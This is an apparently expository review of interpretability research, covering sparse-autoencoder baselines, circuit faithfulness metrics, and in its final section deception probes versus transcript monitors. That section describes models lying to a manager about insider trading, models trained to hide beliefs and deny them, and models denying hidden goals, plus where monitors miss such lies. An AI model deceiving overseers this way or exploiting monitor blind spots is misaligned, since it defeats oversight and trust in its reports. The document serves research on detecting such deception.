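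A member of the DeepMind team replied that they care about detecting harmful intent, and that a large gap still counts against autoencoders, whether the concept isn't a real one for the model or the latents are bad. Both positions are reasonable. The gap is evidence against the latents' added value in classification, but only weak evidence about whether they match the model's own concepts. For example, a latent for the English phrase "living room" may be exactly what the model uses and still fail to detect the same concept in French.

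Another commenter suggested that predicting what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse, would be a better test of the second claim. Researchers define "harmful intent" by their choice of datasets, and a probe trained on their labels will learn that definition. The model may use a slightly different concept, and latents that capture it would have an advantage in predicting the model's behaviour.

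A plain probe cannot find something that nobody was looking for, because it needs labels to start. An autoencoder produces its latents without labels, so losing to a probe is only weak evidence about its value for discovery. It is fairer to compare autoencoders with other methods that need no labels, such as clustering or searching the data by meaning. Marks accepts that searching by meaning was a good baseline in an exercise where teams had to discover what was wrong with a model.

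### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks considers a third use more important, removing a known cue from a classifier without data that isolate the cue. He and his colleagues had demonstrated this in 2024 with a method called SHIFT. They trained a linear probe on Pythia 70M, a small model from 2023, to distinguish nurses' biographies from professors'. In the training data, taken from the Bias in Bios dataset, gender matched profession perfectly, so the probe could succeed by detecting gender. They then examined the latents that influenced the probe and ablated those related to gender, which made the classifier work much better on balanced data.

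A later post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, argued that the task was too easy to support the method. The important latents mostly responded to particular words, which can be deleted without an autoencoder. In a test on another model, a probe that used only token embeddings was trained on the biased data with gendered words deleted, and it reached 92.7% accuracy on balanced data. A probe trained on balanced data reached 89%, and the post attributes the first probe's higher score to the particular random seed.

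Marks agrees that the baseline makes the demonstration less impressive and lowers his confidence that SHIFT will work on harder cases, but he still thinks the general argument holds. Deleting words works for gender because English marks it with a short list of words such as "she" and "Mrs". Nobody could write such a list for, say, whether an answer is true or merely what the user wants to hear. Deletion also requires someone to have noticed the cue already, whereas a list of latents might reveal it. These are good reasons to try SHIFT on a harder task, but the Bias in Bios result does not show that it would succeed there.

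### Autoencoders for models that have learned nothing

A different kind of baseline tests the evidence for the latents themselves. If an autoencoder's latents get equally good labels and scores on a model that has learned nothing, those labels and scores cannot show that the autoencoder has found something a trained model learned.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on three random versions of them. The first version replaced the weights in each matrix with random noise with the same mean and variance as the original matrix. The second did the same but kept the trained token vectors. The third was the model before any training. As a control, they ran the trained model but gave every token a new random vector each time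 it appeared, so the input no longer represented words consistently.

A language model labelled 100 latents from each autoencoder. Given texts with certain tokens marked, it then used the labels to judge whether the marks were in the right places. For the larger models, the trained and random versions had similar AUROCs, while the control was near 0.5. For the smallest model, the random versions scored noticeably lower.

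The random models could do this because random layers preserve a word's identity, as they did when probes on an untrained network labelled parts of speech. If the input is a sparse combination of directions, x = Dz, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives (WD)z, which has the same sparse coefficients z but different directions. An autoencoder can recover a latent for "bank" from either x or Wx, and "the word bank" is an easy label to verify.

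Heap and colleagues found that the latents of trained and random models differ in how their activity is spread over different tokens, even when their label scores do not differ. They measured this spread as entropy, which is 0 bits for a latent that responds to one token and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the random models. They therefore reject the conclusion that autoencoders find nothing learned in trained models. High entropy does not by itself identify abstract concepts, however, because the control, whose latents had no consistent meaning, also had high entropy.

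Averages over latents can hide other problems. Smith and colleagues describe a hypothetical autoencoder in which most latents respond to particular pairs of words and the few others do all the reconstruction. Its average label score would be excellent, even though the latents doing the reconstruction would have no clear meaning. The researchers recommend weighting each latent by how often it is active.

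### Recovering features that researchers planted

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations. Each activation had 100 entries and was built from about 20 of 3,200 random directions. They gave each of four types of autoencoder 3,200 latents and the right number of active latents. They measured explained variance, which works like R² for the whole activation, and counted how many of the planted directions closely matched a latent.

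| Frequency of the features | Autoencoder | Explained variance | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | About 0.67 | Almost none (3 of 3,200 for BatchTopK) |
| Very unequal | TopK | About 0.71 | 43% |
| Very unequal | BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | About 0.71 | 7% to 9% |

When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other results show that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well even when most of its directions are wrong. Many different sets of 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions can reconstruct the same activations reasonably well.

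The 7% to 9% of features that the autoencoders recovered in the unequal setting were almost all common ones. The most common features in that setting were present in about 6% of activations, and the rarest in about 3 in a million. These frequencies imply that the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. An autoencoder that finds only the most common 8% could therefore describe much of what is present at a typical token. It would be far worse at detecting rare concepts, which matter more to someone looking for unusual and dangerous behaviour.

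The planted features were also independent of each other, unlike real concepts. TopK's success did not carry over to real activations, where it had no clear advantage over its random baselines.

### Freezing half of the autoencoder

Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on real activations with one part fixed at or kept near its random starting values. With a frozen decoder, the latents' directions stay random, and the encoder is trained to determine when each latent activates. With a frozen encoder, random weights determine which texts can activate a latent, and training sets the thresholds and directions. With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle).

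The table shows results for BatchTopK sparse autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Probing is the accuracy of a probe that uses one latent, where guessing gives 0.5. The editing test replaces some of the latents' values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". Its score is the average of how often the targeted fact (the country) changes and how often other facts (the language) stay the same.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
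|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match fully trained autoencoders, but no single baseline does well on everything. In their summary of results, the probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen decoder.

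The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it appears. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a real feature orthogonal to that start. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The 0.8 limit therefore leaves plenty of room for learning, so the decoder's interpretability score of 0.88, against 0.90 after full training, does not show that random directions are enough. A stricter limit of 0.95 still allows a similarity of 0.31. Under that limit, the probing score fell to 0.637 and the editing score to 0.681.

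The editing scores should be compared with the score for an edit that does nothing, which is about 0.5 because it would change no targeted facts and preserve all the others. The frozen decoder's 0.554 is barely better than that. At layer 19 and in Llama 3 8B, even fully trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so a tie in those settings mainly shows that none of the edits worked.

The probing results are the strongest part of the case. Fully trained autoencoders were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons, with three training runs each. But with completely random directions, the best single latent achieved 87% of the fully trained version's margin over guessing at layer 12. For JumpReLU at layer 19, it achieved 73%, scoring 0.727 against the fully trained version's 0.813. With more than 73,000 latents to choose from, one will often line up with a concept by chance, so a single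 latent that predicts a label moderately well is poor evidence that training gave it the right direction.

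## What should a circuit be compared with?

A random autoencoder latent can line up with a concept by chance. The usual evidence for a circuit is that it is sufficient for a task, but the strength of that evidence depends on what else would pass the same test.

### Twenty-six heads for choosing a name

The best-studied circuit concerns sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the subject. In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues described a circuit for this task that consists of 26 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019. Early heads detect that "John" appears twice. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) then steer the name mover heads away from "John", so the name movers attend to "Mary" and raise its logit. Some other heads lower the logits of the names they attend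 to, and others take over when the main name movers are ablated.

Kevin Wang and colleagues found these heads by hand, patching activations along particular paths through the model. Later methods automate the search, usually over edges, which are the connections that carry one component's output to another. ACDC tries removing each edge in turn and leaves it out if the output hardly changes. EAP-IG uses gradients to estimate the effect of removing each edge. Edge Pruning trains an on/off switch for every edge, with a penalty for edges that stay on.

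To score a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it. In the original test, they replaced each outside head's activation with its average over prompts that have the same template but three different names. These averages keep what the prompts have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next, and remove the information about which name is repeated. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, give the formula for the resulting faithfulness score, the percentage of the logit difference that the circuit recovers:

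$$\text{faithfulness} = 100 \times \frac{C(\text{Mary}) - C(\text{John})}{M(\text{Mary}) - M(\text{John})}$$

Here M is a logit from the full model and C is a logit from the circuit. The original test averaged each difference over all prompts before dividing. If the full model's average logits are 16 for the right name and 12 for the wrong one, its difference is 4. If the circuit's are 14 and 10.6, its difference is 3.4, and the score is 3.4/4, or 85%. The original circuit scored 87%.

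### A rule that agrees with the model as often

A high score means that the circuit favours the right name by roughly the right amount on average. But many procedures pick the right name, including the rule "name the person mentioned once", which requires no access to the model. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* that GPT-2 small preferred the right name on 99,116 of 100,000 prompts. The rule is always right, so it agrees with the model on 99.1% of these prompts, compared with about 98.8% for the hand-found circuit.

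The rule doesn't describe attention heads and cannot predict the effect of ablating one, so it does not replace the circuit. But agreement with GPT-2 small on the prompts it got right cannot distinguish the circuit from any other procedure that solves the task. The 884 prompts that GPT-2 small got wrong are more useful, because the rule reproduces none of those errors.

### Reproducing the model's mistakes

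Zhang and colleagues therefore measured agreement separately on the prompts a model answered correctly and on those it got wrong. When the model was wrong, the circuit counted as agreeing only if it gave the same wrong answer. They tested the hand-found circuit and three automatically discovered ones on the name task. They also used a docstring task, in which a small four-layer model chooses the next argument in a Python function's documentation from 14 options. That model is wrong on 35% of prompts.

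They ablated the rest of the model by replacing its activations with average activations, with activations from another prompt (resampling), or with constants trained to keep the circuit's output close to the model's. Each cell below gives the percentage agreement on correct answers, then on errors.

| Task and circuit | Averages | Resampling | Trained constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, found by hand (26 heads) | 99.5 / 15.2 | 91.2 / 40.6 | 100.0 / 10.0 |
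| Names, ACDC | 97.3 / 11.8 | 91.5 / 24.8 | 99.7 / 8.1 |
| Names, EAP-IG | 99.1 / 41.7 | 97.8 / 51.4 | 99.8 / 44.0 |
| Names, Edge Pruning | 98.3 / 11.4 | 93.7 / 17.6 | 99.2 / 15.2 |
| Docstring, found by hand (8 heads) | 77.1 / 35.8 | 47.2 / 38.9 | 81.6 / 42.5 |
| Docstring, ACDC (129 edges) | 67.7 / 53.3 | 71.7 / 56.3 | 83.4 / 41.5 |
| Docstring, ACDC (52 edges) | 74.8 / 37.2 | 59.0 / 42.0 | 78.9 / 39.1 |
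| Docstring, EAP-IG | 65.6 / 69.4 | 66.3 / 66.3 | 89.9 / 60.0 |

On the name task with average activations, the circuits reproduced 97.3% to 99.5% of the model's correct answers but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. The automatic methods searched for circuits that matched the model's full output, so the gap does not come from a search that favored correct answers. EAP-IG's circuit reproduced the largest share of errors, but it has 6,498 edges, compared with 402 for ACDC's. Its size may partly explain the result, since a circuit that included the whole model would reproduce every error.

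The hand-found docstring circuit missed 23% of the model's correct answers and 64% of its errors, but its faithfulness score gave little sign of this. With averages, the circuit scored 1.017 on a scale where an empty circuit scores 0 and the full model scores 1.

A smaller gap can also be misleading, because a circuit that simply made more mistakes would match more of the model's mistakes. Resampling raised the hand-found name circuit's error agreement from 15.2% to 40.6%, but the circuit also wrongly chose the subject on 8.8% of the prompts the model got right, up from 0.5%.

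Errors also tend to have a small gap between the model's top two logits, so a small disturbance can change the answer. Zhang and colleagues were therefore able to pair 805 of the 884 errors each with a correct answer that had about the same gap. The table shows how often each circuit chose the subject, which is the wrong name, on these pairs under average ablation.

| Circuit | When the model was right (%) | When the model was wrong (%) |
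|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | 5.1 | 14.8 |
| ACDC | 8.9 | 11.3 |
| EAP-IG | 18.1 | 42.4 |
| Edge Pruning | 7.0 | 11.1 |

For ACDC, the two rates are so similar that the difference could be due to chance. Its circuit is therefore almost no help in predicting which name the model will choose on close calls. The hand-found and EAP-IG circuits are of some help.

Circuits reproduced correct answers more often than errors, and close calls explained more of this gap in larger models. Zhang and colleagues used EAP-IG to find circuits for science exam questions and subtraction in models from 2024. On difficult science questions, a Llama 3.1 8B circuit with 2% of the edges reproduced 80.0% of correct answers and 54.9% of errors, but only 46.7% of the correct answers that were as close as the errors. For Gemma 2 2B on easier questions, gaps of 15 to 21 percentage points remained after matching for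 closeness. A shortage of errors in the data used to find the circuits was not the main cause of the gap. On the difficult questions, 38% of Gemma's answers in that data were wrong, but a circuit with 1% of its edges still reproduced 80.3% of correct answers and 54.4% of errors.

Giving errors half the weight in ACDC's search raised error agreement on the name task from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered correct agreement from 98.7% to 91.0%. Taking the replacement activations from error prompts also helped, but adding a constant to the subject's logit recovered at least as many errors. For Qwen2.5 0.5B, fitting one constant for each answer letter raised error agreement on 169 science questions from 38.5% to 62.8%, and correct agreement from 59.3% to 70.3%. That circuit probably lacked, among other things, the model's response bias toward certain letters.

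### Restoring the missing heads

Zhang and colleagues then searched for heads to restore to the hand-found circuit at particular positions in the sentence. They selected 63 additions, which made the circuit more than three times its original size. On 26,000 new prompts, including 225 errors, error agreement rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while correct agreement fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Error agreement reached only 17% to 41% with random additions of the same structure, and 20% with a constant added to the subject's logit at the same loss of correct agreement. The improvement therefore came from these particular heads, and neither a larger circuit nor a general preference for the subject would explain it.

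The larger circuit still makes many mistakes that the model doesn't. It chose the subject on about 445 prompts, and the model also chose it on only 169 of those (38%). For the original circuit, the share was 16%.

The additions revealed an influence missing from the original account. In one sentence, Courtney gives a bone to Sara, and the model wrongly completes it with "Courtney". For the 137 newly reproduced errors, the team replaced the information that the added heads took from the object word with the corresponding information for "snack". This restored the right name in 107 cases, but 68 of those corrections disappeared when the team held the output of the S-inhibition heads fixed. In these sentences, the object word evidently affects which name the model avoids, although the experiment doesn't show which property of "bone" matters.

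### Random circuits and near neighbours

A circuit should at least do better than a random one. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) built random circuits by adding random paths from input to output until each circuit had a chosen number of edges. The name circuit was significantly more faithful than these random circuits, even those containing 90% of the model.

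Beating a random selection of heads is an easy test. If a task needed all 26 heads and a random selection kept each head with a probability of 0.9, it would keep all of them only 6% of the time (0.9²⁶). A circuit that contained every necessary head would therefore pass even if it also contained many useless ones. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the name circuit's edges, and half of the edges in a circuit for comparing years, with little loss of faithfulness.

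They also proposed three stricter tests:

- The circuit and the full model should be equally likely to outperform each other on a prompt.
- Once the circuit is ablated, the remaining model's performance should be unrelated to the full model's.
- Every edge in the circuit should matter more than an edge added at random.

Two circuits that researchers had built into artificial models passed all three tests. The name circuit and the circuit for comparing years failed all three.

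Later work made the comparison harder by using only fairly good circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of same-sized circuits found by ACDC, EAP-IG and two other methods, and checked whether the circuit with the better faithfulness score also matched the model's answers more often on new prompts. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better score matched them less often. Choosing at random would be wrong about half the time, so the score is useful, but a small lead in faithfulness is weak evidence that one circuit is better.

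Geng and colleagues attribute the failures to ablation, which gives the remaining components inputs they would never receive in the intact model. In 100 cases selected because the wrong ranking persisted, restoring some of the intact model's signals corrected 96. The error rate also varied with the kind of ablation. In pairs made by editing the circuit for comparing years, the score ranked the worse circuit first 4.4% of the time with resampling and 53.4% when activations were set to zero. However, they measured agreement on new prompts with resampling in both cases, so the second figure partly reflects the difference between the two kinds of ablation.

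### One circuit with many scores

Miller and colleagues had already shown in 2024 how much the score depends on such choices. When they ablated edges instead of whole heads, the name circuit's median score was well above 100%, meaning that the circuit put the right name further ahead of the wrong one than the full model did. Resampling lowered the score, and so did ablating at every token position. Some combinations gave scores below zero, which would mean that the circuit put the wrong name ahead.

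The score also depends on whether we average before or after dividing. Suppose the logit difference on two prompts is 4 and 0.1 in the full model, and 3 and 0.5 in the circuit. Dividing the circuit's average by the full model's gives 85%. Dividing for each prompt first gives 75% and 500%, which average to 288%. Miller and colleagues found individual prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent, so a circuit can agree very poorly with the full model on individual prompts even when its average score is near 100%.

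The choice of ablation also partly defines the task. Replacing activations with their averages preserves the information that a name comes next, while setting them to zero removes it. With zeroing, the circuit would therefore have to include the components that compute this information. Miller and colleagues see both choices as legitimate, so a claim about a circuit is incomplete unless it specifies the ablation.

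Two studies from 2026 found that the choice of faithfulness threshold can change which of two models has the simpler circuit. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compared an ordinary model with an adversarially trained one on the name task. The ordinary model needed fewer edges than the adversarially trained one to reach 70% faithfulness, but more to reach 90% (4,000 against 1,000) and 95% (16,000 against 2,000).

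*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) tested whether two versions of a model used the same circuit for simple logical proofs. The top ten attention heads overlapped strongly when Sheng and Fu broke ties in score by a fixed rule, and much less when they broke them at random. If many heads tie, a rule such as "take the lowest-numbered head" will pick the same ones in both models regardless of what those heads do. For groups of connections, the overlap was sometimes close to that of a random baseline.

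### Two circuits with 96 edges in common

If a task has one mechanism, different searches should find roughly the same circuit. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, deliberately searched for alternatives. After finding one circuit for the name task in GPT-2, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 edges, under 4% of the total in each case, and both chose the right name every time. They share 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges found in either. (Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46.)

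Chen and colleagues repeated the search until they had 20 circuits, and the set of edges common to all of them kept shrinking. They also found a circuit with only three edges, none of which was essential, because they could exclude any one and still find another good circuit. They conclude that a discovered circuit is one of many valid mechanisms and should not be called the mechanism for the task.

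The experiments better support the weaker conclusion that many small parts of the network can do the task alone. The intact model may not use them all. Chen and colleagues set everything outside a circuit to zero and optimised which edges to keep under that condition. When they removed the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, no better than guessing between two names, although more than 90% of the second circuit's edges were still in place. Either the shared edges are crucial or the second circuit works only when most of the model is switched off. A score of 100% is also higher than GPT-2's own accuracy in Zhang and colleagues' test. If Chen and colleagues' prompts included any that GPT-2 gets wrong, neither circuit reproduced those errors.

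### Fitting an algorithm to an untrained network

Another approach starts with an algorithm and looks for its variables in the network. For the name task, the algorithm might store whether the giver in the second clause is the first or second person mentioned, and then name the other person. In the example, the giver is John, the second person mentioned. To test the algorithm, a researcher runs a prompt where the first person gives the drink, copies the part of the activation that supposedly stores the giver's position, and inserts it into the prompt about Mary and John. If the algorithm is right, the answer should change from "Mary" to "John". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

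The researcher first has to find where the activation stores the fact. An alignment map φ is a reversible function that rewrites an activation as a part v for the variable and a remainder r. The edited activation is

$$h' = \varphi^{-1}(v_{\text{other prompt}},\; r_{\text{original prompt}})$$

and training adjusts φ until the model's answers match the algorithm's predictions. Most studies use a linear map that only rotates the activation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, also used reversible neural networks with up to eight layers for the name task.

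With the flexible maps, accuracy reached 100% on Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Accuracy was also high for trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learned the task. The eight-layer map fitted the 410-million-parameter model almost perfectly at every stage, including before training, although the model did not begin to learn the task until about training step 3,000. Linear maps came close to a perfect fit only when the model was fully trained, and their accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own.

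Sutter and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, some map will fit any algorithm to any network that solves the task. The two most important assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that for every possible output, each layer has some activation that produces it. A sufficiently flexible map can then recover the whole input from the activation, calculate the variable that the researcher thinks the network calculates, and choose an edited activation that gives the predicted answer. The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn such a map from limited data. In a toy task, even the flexible maps failed to fit one algorithm, which the researchers blame on the maps' limited size.

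In experiments that edit activations, an overly powerful map can fit well whatever the model has learned, just as an overly powerful probe can. Researchers should therefore also fit the map to a randomly initialised version of the model. A good fit with a linear map is more informative, although a linear map, like a linear probe, can miss information that the model encodes nonlinearly.

### Tracing a probe's score to its sources

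Probes can help circuit analysis by showing where information appears. If a probe for the repeated name failed at the final token after layer 7 but succeeded after layer 8, the search for the circuit could focus on what layer 8 adds there. The probe would not show which heads added the information. Ablation can identify components that affect the output, as the head knockout did in the DECOY experiments, but those components may not be the ones that added the information the probe detects.

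*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) directly traces the signal that a linear probe reads. The researchers replace each MLP with a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts the MLP's output with a sparse set of features. The remaining paths are linear enough to calculate how much each feature contributes to a chosen number. Researchers usually choose the next token's logit, but Palit and colleagues choose the probe's score. The result is a graph of the features that made the probe respond to a given prompt.

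For each prompt, they built one graph for the probe and another for the next token, then removed the features found in only one graph or in both. The table shows the change in the probe's score and, in brackets, the share of prompts where the next token changed.

| Model and concept | Score before | Probe graph only | Token graph only | Both graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, toxicity | 102.5 | −61.2 (0%) | −0.7 (100%) | −66.0 (38%) |
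| Gemma 2 2B, truthfulness | 41.9 | −12.0 (25%) | 0.0 (100%) | −38.9 (67%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, toxicity | 0.43 | −0.53 (0%) | 0.00 (100%) | +0.24 (78%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, truthfulness | 0.11 | 0.00 (0%) | −0.02 (100%) | −0.03 (17%) |

Palit and colleagues conclude that separate circuits represent a concept and generate the output. The toxicity results fit this conclusion best. For truthfulness in Gemma, the shared features mattered about three times as much as those found only in the probe's graph, and in Llama the probe-only features had no measurable effect. The method also favours finding separate circuits, because it picks features for their influence on one target and then excludes any it has linked to the other. The results are therefore better evidence that the tracing works than that the circuits are separate.

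The traced features can also show what a probe has learned. Two features in the first layer accounted for most of the toxicity probe's signal, one responding to insults about people's intelligence and the other to swear words and slurs. The probe for multi-step reasoning relied partly on a feature for phrases such as "formal or casual", which appeared in 71 reasoning prompts and in none of the simple recall prompts. The most informative feature for sentiment responded almost equally to positive and negative film reviews. A classifier trained on word counts from the same prompts would show how much of each probe's accuracy vocabulary can explain.

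## When does reading activations beat reading the transcript?

Counting words is a crude way to judge a text, so a team that claims its probe detects deception or a hidden aim should compare the probe with a transcript monitor. A transcript monitor is a classifier or another language model that judges the same conversation from its text alone.

Suppose a model playing a trader receives an inside tip, buys the shares and then tells its manager that it relied on public data. The tip, the trade and the denial are all in the transcript, so any careful reader can spot the lie. A probe that separates such transcripts from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.98 may have detected something about the model's intentions, or it may have used only the tip and the denial, which the activations also encode. If a transcript monitor also scores 0.98, the probe's AUROC is no evidence that the activations added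 anything.

### Probes trained on instructions to lie

Several later studies build on the deception probes that Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained on Llama 3.3 70B in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. According to *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), the training data consist of simple factual statements, each preceded by an instruction to be either honest or deceptive. Each statement stops five words early, and the probe learns from the activations at the last five remaining tokens. The statement is the same under both instructions, so the probe cannot use its words to distinguish them. But attention carries the instruction to those tokens, so the probe could learn to detect that deception is the topic.

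*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares logistic regression with difference of means and sparse autoencoder latents. The tests included a model concealing insider trading and a model deliberately doing badly on safety evaluations. Logistic regression was best at separating deceptive responses from unrelated transcripts.

The probes' AUROCs were between 0.96 and 0.999. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, reports two caveats from the original paper. First, the probes partly responded to scenarios about deception, whether or not the model was deceiving anyone. This matters most when the comparison is with ordinary chat, because a probe that responds to any story about fraud would do well there but worse at telling a dishonest trader from an honest one. Second, the deception in the datasets was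 also visible in the transcript or in the model's written reasoning, so even an AUROC of 0.999 does not establish an advantage over reading the text.

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) attribute 70.6% of the variance in probe performance to the choice of instructions. A single improved probe raised the AUROC by 0.032, while picking the best probe for each type of deception raised it by 0.108. They picked those probes after seeing the results, so the second figure is optimistic, but their tests on synthetic data suggest that the gain is achievable when the type of deception is known beforehand.

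Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported that on a role-playing test, the probe caught 96% of deceptive responses at a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent error in the published code. The paper describes averaging the probe's scores over each ordinary response and setting the threshold at the 99th percentile of those averages, but the code used the 99th percentile of all the individual token scores. With the threshold set as described, the probe caught 73.2%. The corrected threshold must have been higher, perhaps because short responses with high scores contribute few of the tokens. The error does not affect the AUROCs.

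### What a monitor gains from probe scores

Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (2025) proposed a more direct test in *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*. A black-box monitor sees only text, and a white-box monitor also gets information from inside the model. They run the same monitor with and without the probe's scores and calculate the difference:

$$\text{boost} = \text{performance}(\text{transcript and probe scores}) - \text{performance}(\text{transcript})$$

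This resembles conditional probing but uses a monitor instead of a fitted classifier. If the monitor scores 0.95 on the transcript alone and 0.96 with the probe's scores added, the boost is 0.01, even if the probe alone also scores 0.95.

Denamganaï describes the boost that Parrack and colleagues found as weak. The boost was negative on the one dataset where the visible text was enough to tell whether a response was true. An ideal monitor would never have a negative boost, because it could ignore the probe's scores. A real monitor may give a bad score more weight than the transcript, or fail to use a good score. A small boost is therefore evidence about a particular monitor and probe together, and a classifier fitted to both of their scores might gain more. The boost also depends on how well the monitor performs without the probe, since a weak monitor has more room to improve.

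### A rule about what the transcript settles

Denamganaï explains such results with a general rule about where activations can help. Let π be one run of a model, including its weights, input and computation. Let A(π) be the set of claims that are true of that run, and X(π) the part of it that a monitor reads. If the monitor reads x, it can settle the claims in

$$A_X(x) = \bigcap \{A(\pi') : X(\pi') = x\}$$

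A monitor's input settles a claim if the claim is true of every run that would have produced the same input. In the trading example, the transcript settles that the model lied to its manager, so reading the activations adds nothing on that point. But if two models both write "I have no hidden goal" and only one of them has such a goal, the transcripts are identical. The text cannot settle which denial is a lie, but the activations might. A monitor that reads both text and activations can beat a transcript monitor only on questions that the transcript does not settle.

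The rule applies to ideal monitors, but a real monitor may overlook a contradiction in a long transcript that a probe would flag. The definition also leaves out evidence that falls short of proof. If a lie is 60% likely given the text alone and 95% likely given the text and activations, neither is proof, but a monitor that also reads the activations will make far fewer mistakes.

Reading activations can also be preferable because it takes less computation. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* cites 2025 work by McKenzie and colleagues on detecting high-stakes conversations, such as requests for investment advice, which a reader could usually recognise from the text. Their best probe, which learns how to weight tokens, performed about as well as fine-tuned language models used as monitors, with up to a million times less computation. A company that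 wants to check every conversation may care more about that saving than about a small difference in accuracy.

The rule identifies where activations could help, but existing detectors may still fail there. Denamganaï cites *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025), which covers seven kinds of lie. Every detector in that study did worst on lies that could not be identified from the transcript alone.

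### Lies with and without visible reasoning

Cooney and colleagues compared a probe of the Goldowsky-Dill type with a transcript monitor and a fitted output baseline on 32 open models. Each model answered trivia questions under prompts that encouraged honesty or lying, and the team kept only the questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. The transcript monitor, GPT-5.5 Pro, read the conversation and any written reasoning but not the instruction to lie. For the output baseline, the team asked the model 50 unrelated yes/no questions after its answer and classified the differences between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no".

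The table gives balanced accuracy for seven of the models. The first four answer directly, and the other three write out their reasoning first.

| Model | Probe | Log-probability classifier | Transcript monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
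| GLM-5.1 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.98 |

The probe beat the transcript monitor on the first four models but lost to it on the other 28. This fits the rule, since written reasoning often shows that the model can give the right answer. On the first four models, however, the log-probability classifier did about as well as the probe, so most of the probe's advantage over the monitor was also available from the model's output probabilities.

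The monitor's low scores on those four models also understate how informative the text was. The team had removed questions that a model couldn't answer, so a wrong answer was usually a lie. A monitor that flagged every wrong answer would probably have done well. GPT-5.5 Pro instead had to judge whether the model was lying or had made an honest mistake. It also counted a response as a lie only if it rated its confidence at 8 or more out of 10, a threshold the team did not tune.

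Cooney and colleagues then trained two Qwen models to hide particular beliefs or behaviours, producing 13 versions. One version treats the user as a woman, using feminine forms when it translates the user's words into French, but answers that it doesn't know the user's gender when asked. The probe's median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on prompted lies by the same base models to 0.52 on these versions. The log-probability classifier fell from 0.85 to 0.50. A new probe, which reads the activation as the model answers "did you lie?", fell less, from 0.81 to 0.65.

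The transcript monitor scored 0.82, but its task was much easier because the team had kept only responses whose written reasoning showed the hidden belief. The first probe was also better than its score of 0.52 suggests. Its AUROC was 0.75, meaning it ranked a lie above an honest answer about 75% of the time, but its threshold had been set on ordinary responses and was in the wrong place for separating the two.

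*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest example of activations outperforming the transcript. Two models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one of them had it. Probes trained on more varied falsehoods could distinguish the lie from the honest denial.

### Descriptions of activations in English

Some tools produce a description instead of a score. A second language model, the verbaliser, receives activations from the model under study and answers questions about them. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) compared this with giving the verbaliser the original text and no activations. The questions asked for facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. With Llama 3.1 8B in both roles, a verbaliser trained to read activations was right 64% of the time on average,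 and so was the same model without that training when it read the text. With Ministral 8B, reading the text was more accurate, at 68% against 61%.

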